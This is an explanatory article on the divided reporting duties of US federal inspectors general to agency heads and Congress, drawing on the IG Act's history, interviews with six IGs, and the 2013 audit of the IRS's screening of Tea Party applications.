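# Divided loyalties of inspectors general who answer to an agency head and to Congress

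## The two bodies an inspector general must keep informed

An inspector general (IG) heads an independent audit and investigation office inside a United States federal agency. The auditors, investigators and lawyers in this office of inspector general (OIG) check how the agency spends its money, look into fraud and misconduct, and recommend changes. The IG answers to the agency head (the secretary, director or administrator) and must also keep Congress informed of serious problems at the agency. This duty to report to two bodies, neither of which controls the other, is called dual reporting.

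According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), 70 federal bodies had a statutory IG in August 2026, meaning one whose post is established by an act of Congress. The president appoints 33 of these IGs, with the Senate's consent, to cabinet departments and the larger agencies. Another 30 serve in smaller bodies such as the National Science Foundation, where the agency head (sometimes a board) appoints them. The other seven serve under separate statutes in certain intelligence and legislative-branch agencies, where some are appointed by the president and others by the agency head.

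Whoever appoints an IG can generally also remove one. According to *U.S. Inspectors General* (Johnson and Newcomer, 2019), members of Congress can hold hearings with or about an IG but cannot dismiss one. The president, or the head of one of the smaller bodies, must give Congress reasons before removing an IG. Congress strengthened this rule in 2008 and again in 2022, but the rule did not stop President Trump from firing a group of IGs without notice in January 2025.

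### What the IG Act requires

The duty to keep both the agency head and Congress informed comes from the Inspector General Act of 1978 (the IG Act), now chapter 4 of title 5 of the US Code. Congress has amended the act substantially four times, but the main features of this arrangement date from the original text.

An IG reports only to the agency head or the head's deputy. The head has "general supervision" over the IG, but *Statutory Offices of Inspector General* (Kaiser and Duffy, 1998) explains that the head may not ordinarily interfere with the IG's audits, investigations or subpoenas. The head can dispute an audit and ignore its recommendations, but ordinarily cannot stop it.

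This protection did not fully cover IGs' funding. *The Inspector General Act of 1978* (1988), a review of the Act's first decade by the House Committee on Government Operations, gives examples. At the Commerce Department, the IG asked for 12 more staff to audit 900 data-processing systems that cost $200 million a year. The deputy secretary refused after an analysis by the manager responsible for those same systems. At the Small Business Administration, Congress had provided $7.191 million for the OIG in fiscal 1988, but other offices overspent and the agency cut the IG's money along with theirs. The IG got $6.945 million after a vigorous protest. Later in 1988, Congress gave each IG in the larger agencies a separate appropriations account, which makes it harder for agencies to limit IG funding in these ways.

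The duties towards Congress are harder to define. Sherman Funk, who served as IG at the Commerce Department and then at the State Department, summarised them in The Journal of Public Inquiry (1996), the IGs' own periodical. An IG must keep both Congress and the agency head "fully and currently informed". Twice a year the IG must report to Congress on major problems and what the agency should do about them. If a particularly serious or flagrant problem turns up, the IG may also write a special report, which the agency head must send to Congress within seven days. The head may comment on these reports but may not change them.

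Funk thought these duties sounded simple but were hard to carry out. The twice-yearly reports cannot keep Congress "currently" informed in any meaningful sense, since they seldom reached it less than three months after the latest events in them. The seven-day letter is quicker, but few IGs had ever sent one. They feared that Congress would ignore the letter, "a declaration of war to which nobody responds", and that the agency would never take them seriously again. He advised keeping the letter in reserve as a threat. Testimony at hearings informed Congress best, in his view, but it can require an IG to sit beside an assistant secretary who has just described a programme in glowing terms, contradict that person in public, and then go back to working with them on the same programme.

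In 2016, Congress amended the law to expand these duties. An IG must now send any document that recommends corrective action to the agency head, the responsible committees, and any member of Congress who asks. This matters because an IG cannot order corrective action. Johnson and Newcomer note that agencies must respond to recommendations but need not accept them, and that the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute the people an IG has investigated. An IG who wants something to change therefore has to persuade the agency head or get Congress interested.

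The president must choose IGs "without regard to political affiliation", on the basis of their integrity and their ability in fields such as accounting, law or investigations, and an IG may not engage in partisan political activity. Reporting to Congress is not partisan in principle, but when one party controls the agency and the other controls the committee, a report that is useful to Congress is also useful to the agency head's political opponents.

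### Why Congress wrote the office into law

Federal agencies had auditors long before 1978, and a 1950 act required agency heads to maintain internal audit. In 1970 the General Accounting Office, Congress's own audit agency, summarized its reviews of internal audit at 18 departments and agencies. In most cases, the auditor's supervisor was also directly responsible for the activities under audit, so an auditor who found a problem would have to report it to the person it reflected badly on. In its own investigations in the 1960s and 1970s, the House committee found auditors who could not open an audit without their superiors' approval. Some agencies took 20 years to audit all their activities, and some activities had never been audited.

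The Agriculture Department's experience was the most instructive case for Congress. Over nearly ten years, several of the department's units had looked into the dealings of Billie Sol Estes, a Texas businessman, but they barely communicated with one another, and nobody took effective action until a newspaper exposed him. In 1962 the department, on its own authority, created an IG who brought the auditors and investigators together and reported directly to the secretary. L.H. Fountain, the congressman who later sponsored the IG legislation, thought this office generally worked well. But its survival depended on the secretary. Secretary Earl Butz abolished it in 1974 and split up its audit and investigative work, and a later secretary, Bob Bergland, restored it in 1977. The House Committee on Government Operations thought the episode had exposed the "fatal flaw" in any IG not established by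 statute.

Butz made his decision as the same committee was starting to look at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where it found that the central investigative unit had ten investigators and a ten-year backlog of cases. Congress gave that department a statutory IG in 1976 and the new Energy Department one in 1977. The 1978 Act extended the model to 12 more departments and agencies. The Senate committee behind the Act wrote, in a passage the Congressional Research Service quotes, that the model removes "the inherent conflict of interest" in leaving auditors under the authority of the person whose programmes they audit.

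The 1978 Act prevents an agency head from abolishing the inspector general's office, as Earl Butz did at the Department of Agriculture, and direct access to the agency head frees the inspector general (IG) from middle managers. But the agency head still supervises the IG and is responsible for every programme the IG audits. Reporting to Congress gives the IG somewhere else to go when the agency head is the problem. Without it, the Act would have created a more secure version of the earlier arrangement at Agriculture.

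Paul Light's *Monitoring Government* (1993) adds a political reason why both the president and Congress wanted IGs, even though they wanted different things from them. Light distinguished accountability through compliance, which means catching rule violations after they happen, from accountability through rewarding performance or investing in an agency's capacity to do its job. IGs mostly work on compliance, which produces a steady stream of findings and savings that presidents and members of Congress can both claim credit for.

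### The Justice Department's objection

The Justice Department's *Inspector General Legislation* (1977) makes the most thorough case against dual reporting. It is an opinion on H.R. 2819, a forerunner of the 1978 Act that would have put IGs in 11 departments and agencies. John Harmon, acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on constitutional questions, told the attorney general that the bill was invalid because it made IGs "subject to divided and possibly inconsistent obligations" to two branches of government.

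Harmon's argument starts from Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to the president. He took this to include general control over everyone who executes the laws, including the right to coordinate and supervise whatever the executive branch tells Congress. Under the bill, an IG would be an executive officer supervised by an agency head, yet would report directly to Congress without clearance from anyone and would have to hand over any further documents Congress requested. Harmon called such an official "neither fish nor fowl", able to see everything inside the agency but under the control of neither its head nor, in the end, the president.

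Harmon also objected that the duty to hand over documents would leave no room for executive privilege, the doctrine under which presidents withhold some information from Congress. He argued that the duty to give Congress reasons for removing an IG would restrict the president's power to dismiss his own subordinates. He also held that continuous oversight of agencies was not a proper legislative function. This is the weakest of his points, since he conceded that Congress had already passed numerous statutes with similar requirements.

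The changes he asked for would have ended dual reporting. The agency head would have sent the reports to Congress and controlled their contents, the bill would have protected claims of privilege, and the president would not have had to explain removing an inspector general. Congress accepted part of the change to reporting. Under the Act, reports pass through the agency head, who can add comments but cannot change the text. Congress rejected the change on removal and required the president to communicate his reasons to both houses. The House passed the bill with strong bipartisan support, the Senate passed it without opposition, and President Carter signed it on 12 October 1978.

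So the Act regulated the divided obligations that Harmon had complained of but left them in place. Its requirement that the president give Congress reasons for removing an IG embarrassed the president somewhat but protected nobody's job. On the day he took office in January 1981, President Reagan removed every sitting IG, and most of them learned of it a day later from brief form letters. He told Congress that he needed "the fullest confidence" in each appointee, a reason that would fit the dismissal of any official. The House committee concluded unanimously that a wholesale removal went against the intent of the law. Its chairman, Jack Brooks, accepted that the president had the legal power to do it but called it "not a wise thing to do". The administration looked into the dismissed IGs' records only afterwards and found about half of them highly qualified, and six of them eventually got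 posts again. By mid-July it had filled 5 of the 16 positions.

### Patsies and finks

IGs describe their position as straddling a barbed wire fence. *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight* (Laguarda, 2021) traces the image to testimony that Funk gave to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in 1989, when he was the State Department's IG, but Funk recalled using it earlier. He wrote in The Journal of Public Inquiry that he volunteered in the spring of 1982 to host the first of a series of workshops for IGs. He chose dual reporting as the topic because it was the one subject that united them all in "uncertainty, frustration, puzzlement, satisfaction, and terror", and he titled the session "Straddling the Barbed Wire Fence".

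Funk described suspicion on both sides. Agency heads fear that an IG will carry sensitive matters to Congress, so they keep the IG out of regular staff meetings, with the excuse that an IG should have no part in policy deliberations. When Funk arrived at the State Department in 1987 as its first independent IG, the senior staff listened stony-faced, and their silence turned hostile once he explained how he would work with Congress. Then George Shultz, the secretary of state, who had vehemently opposed the law that created the post, put a hand on Funk's shoulder and told the room that he was a full member of the management team and had Shultz's complete trust. The atmosphere changed at once, and Funk knew that he could do the job. A sceptical senator could conclude that the department accepted its IG because Shultz had publicly assured the staff that he belonged to management.

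Funk gave his best-known summary at a hearing on 21 April 1998. As Laguarda quotes him, he told the members that Congress tends to regard IGs as "patsies who sell out regularly to agency management", while agency managers regard them as "finks who leak to Congress on a daily basis". The House Subcommittee on Government Management, Information, and Technology published the hearing record as *The Inspector General Act of 1978* (1999).

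He was generalising from his own career, but others have supplied evidence for both halves of the remark. Eight years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Agency 'Watchdogs' More Like 'Lap Dogs,' Senator Says* (1990), Senate investigators had concluded that IGs too often covered up wrongdoing in their agencies and tried to intimidate people who wanted to expose it. Government Executive (1998) reported a complaint, in its coverage of the 1998 hearing, that some IGs kept problems from Congress or buried their recommendations in their periodic reports. The House committee's ten-year review had already faulted the early IGs at the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to insist on their independence, and an IG at the Interior Department for mishandling an investigation under pressure from the secretary. Scholars of regulation call it capture when an overseer comes to protect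 the organisation it is meant to check.

Laguarda opens his article with a scene that illustrates the managers' side, taken from the memoir of Clark Kent Ervin, the first IG at the Department of Homeland Security. The department's secretary, Tom Ridge, asks Ervin, "Are you my Inspector General?" Ridge adds that he also had an IG as governor of Pennsylvania, but that one was not "constantly criticizing and embarrassing us".

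Funk wrote that some IGs did not mind if members of Congress thought they had sold out to the agency, because those members were unlikely to flood them with requests for reviews. This could give an overworked office an incentive to seem too close to the agency.

### What people mean by divided loyalty

A person who accuses an IG of divided loyalty may mean that the IG has received conflicting orders, that the agency head and Congress expect different things of the job, or only that the IG appears to be taking sides. These problems can occur separately, and fixing one may not fix the others.

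The conflicting orders Harmon had in mind in 1977 do arise. A congressional committee may, for example, ask an IG for confidential material from an open criminal investigation. The IG has a statutory duty to keep Congress fully informed, but the executive branch has a long-standing policy of refusing such requests. In 1989 the IGs' joint council, a forerunner of today's Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), asked government lawyers about this conflict through the chairman of one of its committees. The Justice Department (1989) answered that an IG must decline unless the circumstances are extraordinary, and that the Act's reporting provisions do not require the disclosure. This gave IGs a rule to follow, though it came from the executive branch, which is one side of the dispute.

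Funk made a similar distinction about money. He held that an IG who has accepted the president's commission must support the president's budget at an appropriations hearing, even if it gives the IG's own office little money. At a hearing about a programme, he held, the IG must answer honestly even if that means attacking an administration favourite.

More often the two sides disagree about what an IG is for, without having given conflicting orders. Johnson and Newcomer treat the agency's leadership and Congress as an IG's two principals, meaning the parties on whose behalf the IG acts. Each has its own view of how independent the IG should be, what the IG should account for, and how closely the IG should engage with the agency's management. Statute does not settle these questions, and Laguarda points out that the Act does not define "independence". He regards IGs chiefly as an instrument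 of congressional oversight, and he objects when they join their agencies in enforcing rules against the public, because an IG who has helped to run a programme is badly placed to audit it. Alice Rivlin, who was deputy director of the White House budget office in 1994, wanted IGs to be "agents of positive change" in the management of their agencies. An IG could follow every rule and instruction and still disappoint one of the two principals. How much this matters from day to day depends a good deal on the people involved, as Funk's debt to Shultz suggests.

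An IG who has done nothing wrong can still appear to take sides, because the appearance depends on who gains from a report. Funk, the State Department IG since 1987, faced this problem after he severely criticised Steven Berry, a political appointee at the department, for his part in the search of Bill Clinton's passport files during the 1992 election campaign. The department demoted Berry, and Senator Jesse Helms then hired him as a committee aide to work on the State Department's authorisation bill. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that by August 1993 the bill contained a clause limiting the State Department IG to six years in office, which would have removed Funk. Some Democrats were furious and suspected a partisan motive. A senior Helms aide denied that Berry was involved in the clause and noted that all 19 members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had accepted it without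 objection.

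## How six inspectors general managed relations with both sides

Funk and Ervin wrote after open conflict with one side or the other. *Balancing Independence and Positive Engagement* (Johnson, Newcomer and Allison 2015) examines why some IGs get on better than others with their two principals. The researchers interviewed six serving IGs. In the summer of 2014 they also interviewed 21 members of the IGs' staffs, seven senior agency officials, and two congressional staff members with long experience of IGs. The study, published by the IBM Center for The Business of Government, names no agency because the researchers promised confidentiality.

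The president had appointed three of the six IGs, and agency heads or boards had appointed the other three. Their offices ranged from fewer than 25 employees to several hundred. The researchers had written to ten IGs, but four did not take part. An IG on very bad terms with the agency head has some reason to turn down such an interview, so these six may have had calmer relations than most. At one of the six agencies no senior official agreed to talk, and the evidence on Congress comes largely from the IGs themselves. Johnson and colleagues do not generalise from the six to all IGs. For their 2019 book, Johnson and Newcomer added a survey of IGs to their case studies.

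### Dealing with the agency head

A new IG inherited the previous IG's relations with the agency. In one agency the previous IG had clashed with the leadership, and in another the previous IG had seemed too close to it. Both new IGs met with their agency's leaders to explain how they would work and promised not to play "gotcha games". At a third agency, a memorandum already covered the OIG's authority and access. Where there had been no trouble, the conversation about independence was short and informal.

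Five of the six IGs met the agency head or deputy every two weeks or every month. They discussed recommendations the agency had not yet carried out, records it was slow to produce, overdue replies to draft reports, and requests from Congress. The IGs also used these meetings to tell the agency head about upcoming critical reports before a reporter or committee chairman did. Several IGs said they wanted to avoid surprises and hoped this would build trust.

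Advance warning did not give the agency head a say in the findings. OIGs send drafts to the agency for comment, and the agency can respond to a critical report, but the interviewees gave no sign that anyone negotiated over the text before release. One senior official, at an agency on poor terms with its IG, complained that drafts arrived as though they were final. At an agency with better relations, the OIG discussed forthcoming reports with agency staff to make sure the recommendations were feasible. Asking whether a recommendation will work is good auditing, but it also gives managers a chance to argue for a softer one.

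The IGs also kept out of policy. Four of them did not attend the leadership's staff meetings, and the two who did gave updates or listened. Funk had complained that agency heads used the IG's exclusion from policy as an excuse to keep the IG out of meetings. These IGs gave much the same reason for choosing to stay away. When asked whether the IG belonged to the leadership team, they most often said no. One experienced IG said that an IG who stays aloof may not get information, but "the closer you get, the greater the chance you'll be perceived as captured".

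Junior staff on both sides tried to settle disagreements first, and the IG took the important ones to the agency head in private. None of the six had sent a seven-day letter. One had drafted a letter and talked informally to congressional contacts about the standoff, and the agency gave way under pressure from Congress. This is close to how Funk thought IGs should use the letter.

### Two offices on bad terms with their agencies

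Relations were strained at two of the six agencies. At one of them, the IG said that membership of the leadership team "currently remains unresolved". An OIG staff member thought the agency's leaders saw the office as a necessary evil, and one of those leaders told the researchers that "IG is a dirty word everywhere in the agency". The leaders expected more loyalty than the IG thought proper. They also disliked that the OIG had begun evaluating programme performance, which earlier IGs had not done. One official thought the IG should be "validating" the agency's good performance and helping it with outsiders, including Congress, a role that would have left Congress unable to rely on what the IG told it.

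At the other agency, the dispute was about legal authority. The general counsel regularly challenged the IG's powers, and the agency's leaders did not think they had to provide some information the IG considered necessary. The IG thought about sending a seven-day letter until the two sides compromised on the immediate issue, but the wider disagreement continued.

Both agencies and a third one had formal procedures for settling disputes with the OIG, but interviewees said that people rarely used them or that they did little good. Where the two sides trusted each other, they preferred to talk, or to leave a question open until it came up again. All six IGs, not just those in the strained offices, expressed a strong sense of independence, and agency officials confirmed it. Judging by this small sample, an IG can be independent without being on bad terms with the agency.

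### Dealing with Congress

An agency has one head, but each house of Congress has authorising committees that oversee particular programmes, committees that oversee IGs in general, and appropriations committees that decide the budget. Individual members also send requests, and their staff filter what passes between them and the OIG. Depending on the agency, an OIG might receive a few dozen requests a year or several hundred.

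The IGs and their staffs thought that some requests from Congress were political. Other requests passed on a constituent's complaint or sought "cover" for a decision that affected a member's district. Several interviewees were uneasy about serving an individual legislator's political interests. But they answered nearly every request, and people in two offices said that Congress rewarded or punished OIGs through their budgets. Some agency heads also have influence over their IG's budget. In *Oversight of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency*, Greenblatt (2024), then CIGIE's chair, told a House subcommittee that most IGs at smaller bodies were still funded through their agency's budget.

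OIGs rarely refused a political request outright. They tried to change it into something they could do properly, and Johnson and colleagues collected several methods:

- Staff talk to the requester, the member or committee asking for the work, to find out what lies behind the request. They then make sure that the auditors know the political context.
- The OIG turns a narrow question into a broader one that includes it. It may also help to draft the letter that makes the request.
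- On sensitive matters, the OIG asks for a formal letter signed by several committee members, unless the request comes from the chair or the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party).
- If a request falls outside the IG's authority, the OIG explains what it can lawfully do. One IG tells the requester plainly that the work "would put us at risk".
- If either side wants a quick answer, the OIG insists on the time a proper study takes.

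A request letter signed by several members makes it harder for one member to use the IG, though it helps little when a whole committee majority wants the same result. A broader question can protect the IG from a charge of partisanship because it may also turn up findings the requester would not welcome. But it takes longer and may not give the requester a direct answer. It also means that the OIG and the requester settle the audit's scope (the questions, period and records it covers) in conversations the other party does not hear. A 2013 audit of the Internal Revenue Service later led to a long dispute over who had chosen its scope.

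Congress took much more interest in IGs' independence from their agencies than in their independence from Congress. When the three presidentially appointed IGs first met congressional staff, the staff told them to be independent of the agency and stay out of politics. Hardly anyone discussed how independent they should be from Congress. The two congressional interviewees confirmed this emphasis. One said that the committee watched for capture by the agency, and added that it was "hard to distinguish between capture and incompetence". One also doubted that members of Congress fully understood the job, since some on the oversight committees assumed that IGs were the committee's partners.

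The IGs argued with agency heads when they had to, but they seem to have tried harder to avoid conflict with Congress. One interviewee said, "Conflicts with Congress are avoided." Two offices had drawn criticism from a member of Congress, one for something the IG had done and the other for missing a serious slip by the agency. Both offices put considerable effort into making peace. If an IG leaned too far towards Congress, probably only the agency would complain, and Congress could easily dismiss the complaint as self-interested.

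### Deciding when to tell each side

The IG Act requires inspectors general to keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" but lets each IG decide when to report. Johnson and colleagues list four questions that IGs must answer for themselves, and the interviews show how some IGs did so.

- When should an IG tell Congress about an inquiry, at the start or when it is nearly finished? Two offices regularly sent congressional staff timetables or monthly updates. A congressional staff member did not want daily reports, but thought that something had gone wrong if a committee first learned of a major problem from the written report.
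- What can an IG share, and when? One interviewee said that the OIG sometimes shared findings before it had settled its recommendations. The agency normally sees such preliminary material as well.
- How long should an IG wait between telling the agency and telling Congress? All six offices gave reports to the agency first, but the study records no standard interval.
- Should one side hear what the IG has told the other? OIGs and agencies dealt with Congress separately, without formal coordination. Some IGs told the agency head that Congress was interested in a subject. At one agency with high tensions, an official worried about congressional requests that the OIG had not disclosed.

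Both the agency and Congress can benefit from early notice of an IG's findings. The agency can prepare its response to a bad report, as several did, and a committee can start asking questions before the auditors have finished. An IG who applies the same notice rule every time is at least not choosing the timing to suit one side.

### Four things that went with good relations

Johnson and colleagues drew four "success factors" from the interviews, earlier research and former IGs' books: the IG, the agency and Congress share a view of what the IG is for; the agency and Congress have confidence in the IG; all three respond promptly to one another; and all three put time and staff into the relationship, for instance through regular meetings or an agency official who helps auditors get what they need.

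The study cannot show that these factors cause good relations. Trust and prompt replies are nearly the same thing as good relations, and an agency may reply quickly because it already likes its IG. A shared view of the IG's job explains more, because two people can disagree about the job before they have dealt with each other. OIG staff said that agency heads from private business often had trouble agreeing on the job, since they had never worked with anything like an IG. The researchers therefore advised agency heads to have a long and candid talk with the IG at the outset about loyalties, independence and access to records. They asked Congress to respect the limits that law and resources place on the IG, and to investigate allegations about an OIG's work fully before holding a public hearing on them.

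Tom Ridge and Clark Kent Ervin show what can happen without a shared view of the IG's role. After a difficult congressional hearing, Ridge asked Ervin whose IG he was. According to Ervin's memoir, which Johnson and colleagues quote, Ridge began, "I got my head handed to me over this new report of yours." Ervin answered that the secretary had identified the problem between them. Ridge expected an IG to belong to him, while Ervin thought Congress had as much right to the reports.

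The two men later disagreed in public about how far the pressure went. According to The New York Sun's *Former Watchdog Says He Clashed With Ridge Over Agency Assessments* (2005), Ervin said that Ridge called him in during June and September 2004 and tried to get him to keep material from Congress and present reports more favourably. Ridge called this untrue and said he had never asked Ervin to suppress or withhold a specific report. Ridge's appointment calendars confirm the dates but not what anyone said. Ervin had earlier told CNN that Ridge never ordered him to do anything, which is compatible with Ridge having pressured him without giving an order.

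Ervin says he and Ridge met alone only on those two occasions. The IGs interviewed in 2014 typically met with their agency head that often in a month or two. According to Texas Monthly's *Truth, Justice, and the Un-American Way*, Secretary Colin Powell met with Ervin numerous times when Ervin was IG at the State Department. The difference suggests that the relationship depends as much on the agency head as on the IG's temperament, although Homeland Security was a new department and Ervin was reporting on failures in airport screening, a sensitive subject. He says Ridge's acting deputy, James Loy, asked why the reports had to give a failure rate instead of a pass rate.

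Although Congress received the reports, the Senate never voted on Ervin's nomination. The administration did not reappoint him, and he left at the end of 2004. In *Former DHS Inspector General Clark Kent Ervin on Homeland Security*, an interview with the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, he said losing the job was "not really" a punishment and attributed it to the Senate committee, which had never scheduled a vote.

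### When 47 inspectors general asked Congress for help

Some IGs did turn to Congress for help while the 2014 interviews were going on. On 5 August, 47 federal Inspectors General (2014), out of 72 at the time, signed a letter to both parties' leaders on the House and Senate oversight committees. They complained that agency lawyers were using other laws to override the IG Act, which gives IGs access to all of an agency's records. When a congressman later asked why the rest had not signed, Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's IG, did not think it was necessarily because they had no such problems.

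The letter described three cases. The Peace Corps withheld records of sexual assaults on volunteers because its general counsel interpreted a 2011 law protecting volunteers as forbidding disclosure to the IG. A later agreement gave the IG more of the records, but not all of them. The Chemical Safety Board, a small agency that the Environmental Protection Agency's IG also oversees, refused to provide documents, citing attorney-client privilege. That IG sent a seven-day letter in September 2013, and the House committee addressed it at a hearing nine months later. At the Justice Department, officials withheld records in three reviews, then released them because the reviews were useful to the department's leaders. Although Horowitz had received the records, the IGs objected to this reason because it would let leaders refuse access for reviews that didn't help them.

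Congress responded quickly at first. Three days after the letter, the committees' leaders asked the White House budget director to make sure agencies understood the IG Act, according to Safety+Health's *Congressmen to OMB*. In December 2014, Congress passed a rider, a clause in a spending bill, that barred the Justice Department from using appropriated money to deny its IG timely access to records unless the IG Act expressly limited that access.

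The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Inspectors General* (2015), the record of a hearing on 3 February 2015, shows how much this helped them. Horowitz said that the rider had helped, but that the FBI still insisted on reviewing documents before releasing them, which had delayed his investigations of retaliation against whistleblowers. Kathy Buller, the Peace Corps IG, said that she saw movement in her dispute every time Congress got involved. But she also said that the Peace Corps' country directors, who used to telephone her office for advice, had mostly stopped calling since the general counsel's opinion, a loss that Congress could not easily repair.

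Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, argued on the agencies' behalf that Congress orders them to protect certain information without always making clear whether the order applies to IGs, so an official who withholds a record may be trying to obey the law. Cummings preferred to broker agreements, and his staff had spent months on one between the Environmental Protection Agency, its IG and the FBI. The Republican chairman, Jason Chaffetz, agreed to help but thought that an IG should not have to rely on a member of Congress to get documents. An IG who needs that help has a reason to stay on good terms with the members who give it.

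In 2015 the Justice Department's lawyers issued an opinion denying that the IG Act gave Horowitz's office independent access to all the department's records. Horowitz (2015) told the Senate that the opinion was a serious threat to every IG. Congress unanimously passed the Inspector General Empowerment Act in 2016 to reaffirm the right to that access. Eight years later, Greenblatt testified that agencies still occasionally failed to give IGs full and prompt access. In the IGs' experience, Congress could help most by adding a rider to an agency's appropriation, but only a limited number of agencies had one.

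## The 2013 audit of the IRS's treatment of Tea Party groups

In May 2013 J. Russell George, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reported that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) staff had singled out applications for tax exemption from groups with "Tea Party" in their names. The Tea Party was a conservative movement for lower taxes and smaller government. The IRS conceded George's main finding at the time, and it has held up. But his auditors had kept close to the complaint that prompted the audit and had not examined how the IRS treated progressive groups, and some Democrats came to see him as working for House Republicans. By contrast, the inspectors general whom researchers interviewed in 2014 tried to turn narrow requests from Congress into broader ones.

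### Two complaints from Congress

Most of the disputed applications came from social welfare organisations, which are exempt under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. These groups may take part in election campaigns if that is not their primary activity, and they need not name their donors publicly. Charities, which fall under section 501(c)(3), may not campaign at all. The regulations did not define how to measure primary activity, so IRS staff in Cincinnati had to judge each case. Applications for 501(c)(4) status nearly doubled between fiscal years 2010 and 2012, from 1,735 to 3,357.

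Some members of Congress, mostly Republicans, told the IRS during the 2012 election cycle that it was enforcing the law selectively. Others, mostly Democrats, asked it to investigate whether existing social welfare organisations were campaigning too much. The audit report, TIGTA (2013), describes both complaints in its background section, but the auditors took up only the first. They noted in a footnote that their office was considering a future audit of how the IRS monitored existing groups.

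The auditors set out to determine whether the IRS had "targeted specific groups", delayed their applications, and asked them for unnecessary information, as the applicants alleged. They adopted these allegations almost word for word. They attributed the audit to "concerns expressed by members of Congress" and to press reports, without naming any member. The wording of the allegations limited what the audit could find. An auditor can confirm that the IRS delayed the groups that complained without checking how it treated anyone else, and "targeted" suggests an intention that case files may not show.

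### What the auditors counted

The IRS gave the auditors a list of 298 applications that it had set aside as potential political cases by 31 May 2012. The practice began in early 2010, when a manager in Cincinnati asked a specialist to search for applications from the Tea Party and similar organisations. The specialist also searched for "Patriots" and "9/12", names that other conservative groups used. In August 2010 the unit put Tea Party applications on a list it called "Be On the Look Out". By June 2011 staff were also picking out groups concerned with government spending, debt or taxes, and groups that criticised how the country was being run. Lois Lerner, who directed the IRS's work on exempt organisations, ordered the criteria changed when she learned of them. In January 2012 the specialists went back to criteria based on policy positions without executive approval, and managers replaced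 these in May.

Of the 298 applications, 96 came from groups with "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12" in their names. The number that staff chose because of the groups' names or views may be different, because the auditors could not tell which cases staff had picked out for policy positions. An IRS official argued that the other two-thirds showed the agency was not biased.

To test this, the auditors sampled 338 of 4,510 other applications for 501(c)(4) status. Sixteen showed signs of significant campaign activity and should have gone to the specialists but had not. None of those 16 groups had one of the three names. This was the audit's best evidence of unequal treatment.

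Another of the audit's figures favours the IRS. The auditors could review 296 of the 298 files, and in 91 of them they found no sign of significant campaign activity. Those 91 included 17 groups with one of the three names, about 18 percent of the applicants with those names, compared with about 37 percent of the others on the list. Groups with the names were therefore more likely than the rest to need the review. The auditors still had a good objection to selecting groups by name, because the IRS should look at what an organisation does, but they did not object to the review itself.

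All the groups on the list faced delays, whatever their names. The specialists stopped work for 13 months while waiting for guidance from Washington. By 17 December 2012 the IRS had approved 108 applications and denied none, applicants had withdrawn 28, and the remaining 160 had been open for between 206 and 1,138 days. Potential political cases had been open for 574 days on average, while the IRS normally took 238 days to finish an application that needed more information. It had written to 170 of the groups for further details, and 98 of them received questions that it later judged unnecessary. It asked 27 groups to identify their donors, and 13 of those had one of the three names.

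The auditors did not find that anyone had acted for political reasons, but interviews with the people responsible could hardly have ruled it out. Senior officials and the Cincinnati staff all told the auditors that no one outside the IRS had influenced the criteria, and staff said that "Tea Party" was shorthand for any political case. The auditors could not establish who had written the expanded criteria. They blamed weak supervision and poor knowledge of the law, and wrote that the criteria gave the appearance of partiality.

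TIGTA was less careful before Congress, where it summed up the audit by testifying that "all three allegations were substantiated". One of the three was that the IRS had targeted specific groups, and a member of Congress could reasonably have taken this to mean that somebody had targeted them on purpose.

### How the parties used the findings

The IRS replied to the draft report on 30 April 2013, accepting seven of the nine recommendations and proposing alternatives to the other two. On 10 May, four days before the report came out, Lerner told a meeting of the American Bar Association that selecting cases by name had been "incorrect, insensitive, and inappropriate". The public therefore first heard of the finding from an IRS official, without the auditors' numbers or qualifications.

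Several congressional hearings and investigations followed. Republicans concentrated on the harm to conservative groups, and the majority on the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform stated its conclusion in the title of a July hearing, *The IRS's Systematic Delay and Scrutiny of Tea Party Applications* (2013). Democrats asked why George's audit had not mentioned that the IRS's lists and training materials also contained terms such as "Progressive".

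Sander Levin, the senior Democrat on the House Ways and Means Committee, wrote to George twice in late June. In his reply of 26 June, quoted by People's Pundit Daily (2013), George wrote that his staff had now found 20 applications with "progress" or "progressive" in their names, and that the IRS had treated six of them, or 30 percent, as potential political cases. He contrasted this with 100 percent of applications with "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12" in their names, a comparison that suited the Republicans.

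He had to correct both figures within a month. In a further letter to Levin, dated 19 July, TIGTA (2013) raised the progressive count to 7 of 21, because the IRS had misspelled one group's name on its list. The 100 percent figure applied only to the audit's samples, and the audit's footnotes mention only five applications in those samples with the three names. A search of all 4,510 applications found 12 more with those names that the IRS had not treated as potential political cases by the end of May 2012. The IRS later added four of the 12 to the list and sent a fifth to specialists in Washington. Another did not seem to come from a group involved in campaigns. Of the remaining six, applicants had withdrawn two and the IRS had approved four.

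The corrections probably do not remove the difference between the two sets of groups. Even if only half of the 96 applications on the IRS's list with the three names came from social welfare organisations, the IRS would still have set aside about four in five such applications after allowing for the 12 exceptions, against one in three for the progressive names. But a group with "progress" in its name may not be political, so these rates do not show how the IRS treated equally political groups on each side.

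### Who chose the scope

Democrats argued that George had left out progressive groups because the Republican majority on the oversight committee wanted him to. In June 2013 a spokesman for George's office told reporters that Darrell Issa, the committee's chairman, had asked the office to focus narrowly on Tea Party organisations.

George gave Levin a different explanation. He wrote that his audit had looked only at the names that the IRS said it used to select potential political cases, and that it would be inappropriate for an IG to call any organisation "conservative" or "liberal". His explanation is compatible with the spokesman's, since Issa could have asked for an audit about the Tea Party and the IRS could then have supplied only names of that kind. An IG who wants to stay out of politics also has good reason not to sort taxpayers by their opinions.

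George's explanation does not account for everything. His auditors had the IRS's lists and could see that they included more than Tea Party groups. They wrote in a footnote that they had not examined whether the other names were appropriate. Most of those entries concerned fraud, abuse or links to terrorism, but some appeared to be political. George's office gave the lists to the acting IRS commissioner and to staff of the two tax-writing committees only after publishing the audit. The office could also have made a comparison without labeling groups as liberal or conservative. Once Levin asked, it counted applications from groups with "progressive" in their names and sent him an answer within days.

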